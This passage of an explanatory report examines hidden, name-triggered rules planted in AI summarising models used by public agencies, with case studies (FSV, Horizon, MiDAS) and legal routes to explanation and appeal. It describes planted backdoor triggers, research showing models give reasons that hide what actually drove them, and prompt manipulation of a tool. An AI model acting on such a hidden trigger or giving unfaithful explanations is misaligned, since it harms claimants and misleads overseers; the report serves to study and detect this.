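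The main difference between FSV and a rule in a model's weights is that FSV was a written list. Any official with access could search it for a name, and when the data protection authority opened its investigation, the tax authority could hand over a backup from before it had started deleting entries.

Even the backup could not show who had viewed, changed or exported an entry, because the system had not logged this. Staff had also copied entries into spreadsheets that colleagues without access to FSV could read. The tax authority, the Belastingdienst, reported in its *Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling* (2024) that information about 510 people had gone to other organisations by email. It found no effect on those people but could not rule out other disclosures.

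No complaint or appeal exposed FSV, because the people on the list did not know it existed. An internal privacy check found serious problems in April 2018, and a fuller assessment in November 2019 recommended replacing the system. FSV was still running when journalists from RTL Nieuws and Trouw sent questions about it on 10 February 2020. The responsible ministers told parliament that they had learned of FSV through these questions, eight days after the journalists sent them (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The tax authority switched FSV off on 27 February, and the journalists published the internal assessment within two days.

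The authority had therefore run FSV for 22 months after its own staff identified the problems, and for 17 days after the press asked about it. The data protection authority later fined it €3.7 million. Computable's *AP legt fiscus recordboete op voor zwarte lijst* (2022) reports that the record amount reflected how serious the violations were, how long they lasted and how many people they affected.

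### Horizon: known errors and missing disclosure

Fujitsu's Horizon system has kept the accounts of British post office branches since 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. When a bug created a false shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted the subpostmaster. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports around 1,000 wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015.

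Subpostmasters could see that their accounts did not balance, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence that would have explained why. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors. Its staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office publicly denied for years. Defendants who suspected the software therefore had little evidence to support them, and the courts presumed that computers were working correctly. In 2021, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Hamilton v Post Office* that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose the system's problems to defendants.

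By 2004, an independent expert in a civil case had examined the records of one branch in Lancashire and concluded that its Horizon equipment was defective. The Post Office settled the case, so no court ruled on the expert's findings. Helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else was having such trouble. Many learned otherwise only in 2009, when the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters and others came forward.

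Two of the bugs affected few of the network's more than 11,000 branches: one affected 62 and the other 14. Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, described them in an interim report in July 2013. Fujitsu discovered the 62-branch bug through its own monitoring. The Post Office did not know about the 14-branch bug until it recurred a year later and a subpostmaster reported an unexplained shortfall. Monitoring and a year of complaints could therefore both fail to reveal a fault at 14 branches.

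A group of 555 claimants finally obtained the technical evidence by suing. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu could insert transactions without a subpostmaster's knowledge. The judge ruled after experts for both sides had studied Fujitsu's internal records, including the log of known errors. The judgment came about 15 years after the expert's report on the Lancashire branch.

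The public inquiry that followed held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses and disclosed 274,604 documents to the participants (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the first volume of the inquiry's report, which covers the harm to victims and their compensation. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior and some junior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports. He also found a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result of the scandal.

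The inquiry's volumes on who knew what, and when, had not appeared by July 2026. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest date and called even that unlikely. It also reported that the police were waiting for the inquiry's findings before recommending any charges. The Post Office has paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to its *We apologise unreservedly*.

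### MiDAS: fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. It could treat a missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud, without any official looking at the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefit, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount and interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

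Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, that MiDAS also spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period. This averaging, the same mistake Robodebt made with annual pay, would make an honest claimant who worked only part of the period look dishonest.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and 85% were wrong. In an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings, 93% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. But an error rate of 44% shows that involving an official is not much of a safeguard if the official relies on the system's output.

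People who dealt with many claimants saw the pattern first. Lawyers at a University of Michigan law clinic kept meeting clients with similar stories, and wrote to the US Department of Labor about them in May 2015. The United Auto Workers union and several claimants had sued Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in April. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that summer, and in a 2017 settlement it agreed to review the old ones. In a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. The state then settled for $20 million.

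### Who could see the pattern

| System | People or cases affected | Who held the evidence | What forced a change | Time from warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 381,000 people repaid | Two government departments | Test cases in court | Five years from the first legal advice |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Tens of thousands of parents | Tax authority | A lawyer with many clients, journalists, members of parliament | Five years from the first group's loss of benefits |
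| FSV | At least 244,273 people listed | Tax authority | Questions from journalists | 22 months from the first privacy check |
| Horizon | Around 1,000 people convicted | Post Office and Fujitsu | A lawsuit by 555 people | 15 years from the first expert report |
| MiDAS | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings | Unemployment agency | Lawyers with many clients, lawsuits | Under two years from launch |

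Technical or legal review usually found the fault early. Human Services compared averaged debts with correct ones before Robodebt started, the Dutch tax authority's privacy staff identified FSV's problems, and Fujitsu logged Horizon's errors. But the organisation that received these findings could keep them private, and usually did. Change came when someone outside the organisation obtained the evidence through a court or the press.

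Complaints and appeals were a poor way to expose these failures on their own because each one concerned a single person's money. A tribunal could cancel one recipient's debt without anyone telling the next recipient. A subpostmaster could prove that the till was short but not that the same thing had happened in another town. The organisation received all the complaints and was in the best position to compare them, but its staff had a procedure for closing each case and little reason to ask what the cases had in common. In *Learning from merits review*, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman now advises every agency to study tribunal rulings for wider lessons.

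Complaints became effective once somebody collected them. The Dutch lawyer, the Michigan clinic and the subpostmasters' group could each compare dozens or hundreds of cases, but only because the faults had affected many people, or people who already had something in common, such as a childminding agency.

### When only 50 people are affected

A rule that affects 50 people in a million would probably not produce such a collection. Suppose again that the agency in the running example refuses 400,000 claims a year, including all 50 targets', and that one in ten people appeals. There would be 40,000 appeals, only five of them from targets. If 100 advice centres each handled 400 of these appeals, the chance that any two targets went to the same centre would be:

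1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96) = about 10%

Even then, an adviser would have to connect two cases out of 400 when all they shared was that a summary had left something out. If one in ten of MiDAS's 40,195 automated fraud findings had been brought to the same 100 centres, each centre would have seen about 40.

A hidden rule is more likely to be exposed if its targets know one another. A rule that favoured one large employer would harm its former workers, who might belong to the same union or use the same lawyer. A rule against a government's exiled opponents might affect people who meet regularly and discuss their asylum claims. But if the targets are strangers, or if the rule helps them, nobody is likely to bring their cases together.

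If someone has secretly planted a rule in a supplier's model, the agency might also have no document mentioning it for a journalist or a court to obtain. The inquiries into Robodebt and Horizon relied on emails, legal advice and error logs, which existed because officials and engineers knew about the faults. A duty to assist the Ombudsman would not expose the rule, because officials could truthfully answer that they knew of no problem.

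The agency would therefore have to look for the rule itself, with tests that cover everyone it serves. If a screen of a million names found 46 targets, the agency would face much the same choice as Human Services did after its tribunal defeats. It could reopen the 46 files and tell nobody, but that would leave the other agencies using the same model, and the four targets the screen had missed, without any warning.

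## What explanation is the person owed, and would it expose the trigger?

An agency has to explain its refusals even if it never looks for a hidden rule. If those explanations gave the real cause, each of the 50 people in the running example would learn that the model had left out a fact. But the official who writes the letter doesn't know about the omission, so they can honestly give the wrong cause.

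Administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, requires them to give reasons partly so that people can decide whether a challenge is worth making and on what grounds. Reasons also let a court or tribunal check whether the official considered the right things. Having to write reasons makes the official go back to the evidence, although this helps less if the official rereads only the summary.

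Some duties to explain apply to any decision, while others apply only when a computer makes the decision. An agency whose model just writes summaries can usually argue that the second kind doesn't apply.

### United States: grounds for refusal and a fair hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process, and the Supreme Court treats welfare benefits as a kind of property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court held that New York could not stop welfare payments without first giving notice, reasons and a hearing, and that the decision-maker had to state the evidence behind the decision. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the amount of process depend on what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much an extra safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government. A claimant could argue that sending people the model's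 summary is a cheap safeguard against a serious mistake.

The Administrative Procedure Act also requires federal agencies that refuse a written request to give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless the grounds are obvious. The Act does not cover Colorado's labour department, which is a state agency, but the department is still bound by due process.

These duties apply whether or not a model summarised the file, but they don't clearly require the agency to mention the model. A court might treat the model as just another assistant. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court accepted that subordinates may sift and analyse evidence for the deciding official, provided that the official actually considers the evidence.

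*Cushman v. Shinseki*, a 2009 case about a veteran's disability claim, is closer to a hidden omission. A federal appeals court found a violation of due process because the decision-makers had relied on an altered medical record that made the veteran look less disabled. Their stated reasons may have followed sensibly from that record, but the process was still unfair. A claimant could make a similar argument about a summary that left out the decisive fact, if they knew it had been left out.

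### England: no general duty, but a strong one in asylum cases

English common law doesn't generally require officials to give reasons for their decisions. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords confirmed this but held that fairness can require reasons when the stakes are high, as they were for the life prisoners in that case. Asylum applicants don't need to rely on *Doody*, because the Immigration Rules already require officials who refuse a claim to state their reasons in fact and law.

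Those reasons can be short. *South Bucks v Porter* (2004) requires them to explain the conclusions on the "principal important controversial issues", not on every point. Asylum decisions face closer scrutiny. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), the legal opinion cited earlier, explains that courts expect the reasoning to show that the official properly considered every factor that might help the applicant.

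This gives the applicant a chance to notice if her refusal letter omits something, such as the police visit to her brother's house. But she cannot tell whether the official dismissed the visit as unimportant, overlooked it in the transcript, or never saw it because the summary left it out.

In a 2005 case about a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy, the English Court of Appeal accepted that ministers can rely on their officials' briefings, but rejected the idea that a minister automatically knows whatever the officials know. A briefing that leaves out something essential can therefore make the decision unlawful. Open Rights Group's barristers apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that it is not enough for the tool to have processed a fact if the decision-maker never considered it.

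### European data protection: when does a computer decide?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 gives people the right to access their personal data and, at least where Article 22 applies, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

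In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a woman who had been refused a loan asked a German credit agency how it had calculated her score. The agency argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the person might get no explanation, because the lender does not know how the agency calculated the score.

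This reasoning partly fits a summarising model, since a caseworker also cannot explain how the model chose its facts. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. A summary does not recommend a result, and two officials could read the same one and decide differently. The reasoning would fit better if the model ranked claims or suggested a refusal. For an ordinary summary, the person would probably have to show that officials relied on it instead of the transcript, and even then, extending the reasoning from scores to summaries would be new.

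*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

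The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so these two rulings can influence its courts but do not bind them. In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Organisations may now make more kinds of automated decision, but they must tell the person about any significant one and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

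Suppose an asylum official reads only the summary, thinks hard about it for an hour and refuses the claim. The Home Office could reasonably say that a human was meaningfully involved, because the official weighed the claim and could have granted it. Yet the model chose all the evidence about the applicant that the official saw. The test of meaningful human involvement works well against officials who approve a computer's answer without thinking, but a hidden omission affects the decision earlier, by changing the evidence the official weighs.

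### The EU AI Act and France

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to covering this situation. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right can apply even when a human makes the decision, provided it is made "on the basis of" the system's output. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some that help to examine asylum claims or assess eligibility for public benefits.

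An agency could still argue that its summariser is exempt. The Act does not treat a system as high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. A tool that indexes documents probably qualifies, but the argument is much weaker for one that selects which parts of a 50-page interview an official sees first, because leaving out one fact can change the outcome.

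Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would keep that date but delay the rules that define a high-risk system, until December 2027 at the latest for asylum and benefits. An agency could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect while those rules are delayed. The article does not bind the Home Office in any case.

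France has set stricter conditions for decisions that an algorithm makes alone. In June 2018, its Constitutional Council ruled that an agency must control its algorithm well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it handled their case. An agency therefore cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

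A language model with fixed weights does not revise its own rules while it summarises files, so the ban might not apply even if the model made the decision. The duty to explain the algorithm in detail would be harder to satisfy. Under the ruling, neither applies when an official makes the decision. However, France's administrative code separately requires an agency to disclose when it has based an individual decision on algorithmic processing and, on request, to explain how much and in what way the processing contributed. An official's involvement does not automatically remove these duties, though the agency might dispute whether a summary counts as a basis for the decision.

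### The dispute over the Home Office's asylum tools

None of these general duties has led the Home Office to tell asylum applicants about its summarising tool. On 27 April 2026, the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the Home Office does not release details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that introducing AI had not changed this. An MP asked again whether the department would inform people, and ministers gave the same answer the next day. Illingworth reports that Norris's successor, Anna Turley, wrote in August that applicants are "not specifically told". Illingworth adds that applicants can correct the record of their interview but not the summary.

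Open Rights Group's barristers argue that fairness gives applicants a common-law right to know that the Home Office is using AI, how it is doing so, and what the summary contains. They say the right is strongest for the summary because the applicant supplied the information and is well placed to correct it. They consider it "likely to be unlawful" that applicants appear not to know.

Later accounts sometimes stretch that conclusion to the tools themselves. Alsherif and Deen write that the opinion found the tools likely unlawful, while Doughty Street Chambers' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making at significant risk*, a notice from one of the barristers' chambers, describes a significant risk that they are. The second description is closer to most of the opinion. The barristers also thought it unlikely that the Home Office has a legal duty to follow the whole of the government's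 *AI Playbook*, a set of guidelines for departments, although they expect courts to use it when judging what is reasonable and fair. Open Rights Group, however, reports the opinion as saying that failure to follow the *Playbook* is likely to be unlawful.

The Home Office's main defence is that an official decides every claim. In the freedom of information response that the barristers quote, it said it would not inform applicants because the tool is an additional aid and officials must still review the full transcript. Home Office quality checks assess whether the official considered all the documents submitted. In October 2026, a spokesperson said officials cannot use the tools in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

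This defence has some force. The barristers accept that missing evidence is not a problem if the official properly considers all the source material, and they do not think officials have handed their decisions to the tool. Officials have always relied on notes and colleagues' summaries without sending them to applicants, and a court might be reluctant to create a right to see every working document.

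But the defence depends on how officials use the summary. If they rely on it at the expense of the transcript, the barristers see a significant risk that officials will decide cases without relevant evidence. The barristers based their concern about errors on the pilot's 9% error rate, and the Home Office's specialists have since failed 45 of the 203 live summaries they checked. An applicant who could see the summary would not have to trust the tool or rely on the official to read the transcript.

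The barristers also say that not telling applicants about the tool would breach their right under data protection law to an explanation of why the Home Office is processing their data. This argument seems weaker than the one about fairness, because the provision they cite concerns the purpose of the processing, and the Home Office could answer that the purpose is to decide the asylum claim.

The right to see the summary looks stronger because it applies whether or not a computer made the decision. In *YS* (2014), a case about Dutch residence applications, the EU Court of Justice held that facts about an applicant in an internal immigration document are personal data, but the legal analysis is not. The Home Office's summaries consist largely of such facts. British law has an immigration exemption, but it applies only where disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control or certain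 investigations. The barristers could not foresee how it would apply.

A summary that leaves out the police visit may contain no inaccurate statement to correct. The GDPR also lets people have incomplete data completed, which fits an omission better. But the applicant would first have to see the summary, and she has little reason to request it because nobody has told her it exists.

The Home Office withheld the tool's prompt, citing cyber security and possible abuse. The barristers find this hard to understand. The concern has some basis, because someone who knows the prompt may find it easier to write text that manipulates the model. It is weaker for a tool that reads interview transcripts, because an applicant would have to say the manipulative words to an official. The Home Office could reduce the risk by showing the prompt to an independent inspector instead of publishing it. Bot Mutiny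 reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but will not say which ones it is considering.

In June 2026 the Information Commissioner ruled that the Home Office could withhold requested information about the pilot's evaluation. According to ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Commissioner's grounds were that the information related to developing government policy and that someone had provided it in confidence. The ruling concerned the public's access to information, not an applicant's right to see data about her own case.

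### Stated reasons that were not the cause

An agency that asked the model why it wrote what it did, hoping to improve its explanations, would often get a convincing answer that didn't describe what happened. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the total and another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

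*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this kind of gap occurs. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were usually longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

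In another experiment, closer to a planted rule, the same researchers trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of their explanations.

Older models did no better at disclosing such influences. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions and invent reasons for it. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported answers biased by this or a similar cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

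Other results are more encouraging. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions with no planted hints, asking in separate prompts whether X was larger than Y and whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave plausible arguments each time. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of inconsistency in 13% of the pairs tested, but a version of GPT-4o did so in only 0.49%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned first, in 0.04%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that models nearly always revealed a hint in their reasoning if it was too complicated to use without working through it in writing.

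A model can match a name with almost no reasoning, so a rule about one claimant resembles the simple hints that models often failed to mention. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, the model likewise seldom mentioned the applicant's religion, even when changing it had changed the decision.

All these tests concern decisions or answers to questions, whereas a summarising model may give no reasons. The applicant receives only the official's explanation. It may accurately describe the official's reasoning about the claim, but the official cannot mention a fact that the model left out of the summary.

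### Which explanation could reveal a name?

Suppose the asylum applicant whose brother the police visited is refused, and her name is the trigger. The table shows what she might learn from different explanations.

| Explanation | Example | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| General logic | "A language model condensed your interview transcript." | That a summary exists. It would expose the trigger only if the rule were in a prompt or filter that the agency disclosed |
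| Reason for this decision | "You gave no evidence that the authorities have looked for you." | The omission, because she knows she gave that evidence |
| Facts that would have changed it | "Evidence of police interest could have led to a different decision." | The omission |
| Effect of changing her name | "The summary included the police visit in 6 of 20 runs under your name and 20 of 20 under another." | The omission and the trigger |

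A description of the system's general logic is the same for everyone, so in a million cases it can be accurate for 999,950 people and misleading for the other 50. Such a description would have exposed the line about Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt, but not a rule in GPT-4o's weights.

The specific reasons are more useful because the applicant can compare them with what she said. The comparison works best when the letter states what evidence was missing. If the letter says only that her account did not establish a real risk, she may not notice the omission.

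*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could support telling her whether a different name would have changed the result, since a name is personal data and the Court suggested explaining the effect of different data. But the ruling does not specify which data to change. A credit agency would naturally change the customer's income, and an asylum official would consider stronger evidence of persecution. Neither would think of changing the name unless they already suspected a problem. The ruling also concerns automated decisions, so it may not help someone whose claim an official decided.

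The agency would have to run the comparison itself instead of asking the model what would have changed. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to alter a case so that their own decision would change. The models usually changed more than necessary, which revealed little about what had mattered. When asked for the smallest possible alteration, they often changed too little to affect the decision.

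An agency could offer a real comparison to anyone it refuses. In the running example, it refuses 400,000 people, including all 50 targets. Suppose one refused person in ten asks for the comparison, and the agency runs each file 20 times under the real name and 20 times under a pseudonym. That is 40,000 people and 1.6 million runs. The chance that at least one target asks is:

1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%

On average, five targets would ask. Suppose the model omits the decisive fact 70% of the time under a target's name and never under a pseudonym. If the agency investigates whenever the fact is missing at least ten more times under the real name than under the pseudonym, it would catch nearly all five. If 4% of the other files are borderline, meaning the model is equally likely to include or omit a fact under any name, they would produce about two false alarms.

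The agency would then have good evidence of a rule after hearing from only a few of the people affected, and could screen everyone else. Requests would not reveal a rule that helped people, or a trigger made only of facts. People can also ask for the comparison only if they know that a model summarised their case, and the Home Office does not tell asylum applicants when this happens.

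## How can a person contest a decision when the fault is hidden?

A person who loses a claim can appeal without knowing why the summary of her case was wrong. She only has to show that she qualifies, and the evidence for that is usually still in her file. An appeal is therefore a fairly good way to correct the outcome, but a poor way to find a hidden rule, because the people hearing it can decide the case without asking why the summary was wrong.

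A claimant would need access to the system itself to find the hidden rule. Courts have made agencies disclose simple formulas, but she could not read a language model's weights if she received them. She would need someone to run the model on her file again.

### One claim, from review to court

Suppose one of the 50 targeted people in the running example is a care worker who quit because her employer kept leaving her alone with too many patients. She mentions in her claim that she complained to her manager twice, which gives her a good reason for leaving under the agency's rules. The model omits the complaints from its summary, and the adjudicator refuses the claim.

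A person's options might resemble those in Michigan, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) describes. A claimant whom the state's unemployment agency accused of fraud had 30 days to ask it to reconsider. She could then appeal to an administrative law judge, ask for a rehearing, appeal to a commission and finally go to a state court.

If the agency's reviewer reads only the summary, the care worker will lose again. A new summary will probably omit the complaints too if the model omits them 70% of the time when the claim is under her name. A reviewer who reads the original claim will find the complaints and reverse the decision, but will probably record the error as the adjudicator's oversight.

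At a hearing, the claimant can describe the complaints herself. The judge decides from the file and her testimony whether she qualifies, and may not know that a summary exists. She wins, and the agency pays her. The ruling states that she complained twice and had good reason to leave, and it would be the same if an adjudicator had skipped a page. Nobody has learned anything about the model, which will summarise her next claim under the same name.

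If the judge also misses the complaints, the claimant can often appeal further only on a point of law. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), an asylum case, the English Court of Appeal accepted that an unfair mistake about an established fact can be an error of law. The mistake must have mattered to the decision, and the claimant must not have been responsible for it, but she doesn't have to show how it happened.

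### Publishing choices, data and assumptions

In the Netherlands, the government may have to disclose how its software works before anyone asks. In one case, an environmental group challenged permits for six farms near protected nature reserves. Officials had relied on a national programme for controlling nitrogen pollution and on AERIUS, the software that calculates how much nitrogen each farm deposits.

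In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the Raad van State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, warned that an automated decision system can be a "black box" to the people affected. They then cannot check the basis of a decision, which puts them at a disadvantage against the government in court. The court required ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme fully, in good time and without being asked.

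The court then applied this standard to the programme's forecasts. Officials expected nitrogen pollution to keep falling, although ammonia levels in the air had not fallen since 2000. They said they had allowed for this, but their documents did not show how. They also called their assumed economic growth rate of 2.5% a safety margin but did not state what growth they expected, so nobody could tell how large the margin was. The court found both explanations inadequate. In 2018, the Dutch Supreme Court required similar openness about automated home valuations used for tax.

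In the United States, disabled adults in Idaho won access to a formula that had reduced their support. The state's health department used software to set each person's annual budget under Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The software started one woman's budget at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, along with other adjustments, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The state had called the formula a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil-liberties group that represents the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs won an injunction that made the formula public, and an appeal court upheld the injunction in 2015.

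Once the plaintiffs could investigate the tool, they found serious problems. The department had collected 3,512 people's records to build it, but the software could use only 733. The department had never checked how many people received too little. When staff could still reconsider the tool's figures, they had raised 62% of the budgets. The department answered that the average person spent less than their budget, but the court replied that "averages do not negate specifics". It ruled that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process.

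Disclosure worked in Idaho because people could check the arithmetic. A claimant could not check a language model's weights in the same way.

### A chance to test the result

A case about teachers in Houston is more helpful. The school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to judge how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having much more access to the code than an individual teacher would.

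The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas compares the teachers' case with *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over positive drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so another laboratory could not check the results. The appeals court ruled that due process required a chance "to test on their own behalf". The Texas court held that teachers had the same right to test their scores.

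The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The court rejected this because the district's own policies used low scores to decide which teachers to remove. An agency could make this argument more strongly about a summary, because a summary contains no recommendation. The care worker would need evidence that the adjudicator had relied on the summary instead of her original claim.

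The Texas court rejected the teachers' other claims and did not issue a final judgment on this one. The parties settled in October 2017, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss any teacher who could not independently test or challenge them.

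### Trade secrets and security

The Texas court did not require SAS to reveal its method. It reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the right remedy is to overturn the policy of using it and let the algorithm stay secret. An agency that wanted to keep using a supplier's model would then have to find a way for claimants to test its output.

In another compromise, the Idaho court ordered the department to let people use the relevant parts of a published assessment booklet in appeal hearings, and suggested a protective order to restrict who else could see them. Part of each person's budget depended on scores from the booklet, and a few points could change the budget by thousands of dollars. The department had barred the booklet from hearings because its publisher feared copying and wanted to keep the questions confidential, but nobody could prove a scoring error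 without showing the booklet to the hearing officer. The ACLU of Idaho (2023) reports that the court later refused to let the state keep the procedures for a different assessment tool secret.

A protective order could also address most security concerns about a system prompt or an output filter. Freedom of information exemptions, such as those the Home Office has relied on, limit what the public can obtain, but they do not determine what a court can order an agency to disclose to someone challenging its decision.

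A claimant usually has to give the court some reason to order disclosure. This is difficult when the evidence of a fault is inside the system she wants to examine. A judge may see her request as a fishing expedition, a search for evidence without any particular reason to expect it.

### Who has to prove what?

The Michigan case shows that proving fault in a system is much harder than winning an appeal. Four people sued over the questionnaires and notices used by MiDAS, the state's automated unemployment system, after it had flagged them for fraud. The trial court refused to let them represent everyone affected. By 2023, years of disclosure had narrowed their case, and they had to support each claim with evidence instead of allegations.

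The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit then ruled for the two remaining supervisors. U.S. officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The court found no earlier case that would have warned the supervisors that these notices and appeal procedures were inadequate, and it did not decide whether they were. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

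An earlier claim that the state had denied people equal protection had also failed. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of the earlier appeal, explains that the claimants had not alleged that officials intentionally singled them out. The care worker has been singled out, but perhaps by a supplier's employee whom nobody at the agency has met, so the agency could truthfully answer that it did not intend this.

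| Route | What the care worker must show | Must she identify the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal on the full file | She qualifies for the benefit | No |
| English appeal on a point of law | An unfair mistake about an established fact affected the decision | No |
| US due process claim | She had no fair chance to answer or test the evidence used against her | Not necessarily |
| US equal protection claim | A public official or body intentionally treated her differently from similar people for no rational reason | Yes |
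| US damages claim against an official | That official violated a clearly established right | Yes, and who was responsible |

A claimant in England could face a further obstacle if an agency prosecutes them for fraud using records produced by a model, because criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. According to the UK government, anyone who relied on a computer document before 2000 first had to prove that the computer was working properly. The EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), published by a body for expert witnesses, explains that the burden still shifts back if a defendant can show the software may have been faulty. The subpostmasters prosecuted over Horizon had great difficulty showing this, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence.

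The government began reviewing the presumption in January 2025 with the Ministry of Justice's consultation *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A peer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* called it "a backward step", because a workable proposal for reform already existed. The academic project PROBabLE Futures (2025) argued in its response that the presumption was out of date for generative AI.

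The presumption was still in place in February 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti and three other peers proposed an amendment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). JUSTICE, a law-reform charity, explains in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that the amendment would let criminal courts admit computer evidence only if it met certain conditions. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that Lord Stockwood, a minister, said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion".

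Reversing the presumption would help people accused because of a software bug, but it might not expose a hidden rule. The Texas court treated a teacher's score as accurate if SAS's software had calculated it correctly from the right data. Whether the score measured good teaching was a separate question. The model could be working correctly in the same sense when it omits the care worker's complaints, because its weights produce that output. An agency could therefore prove that nothing had malfunctioned even if it had mistreated her.

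### Running the claimant's own file again

People who allege unequal treatment usually point to someone in a similar situation who did better. The care worker will struggle to find one, because no other claimant's file is quite like hers. But the model can summarise her own file under other names, which could give her a comparator who differs only in identity.

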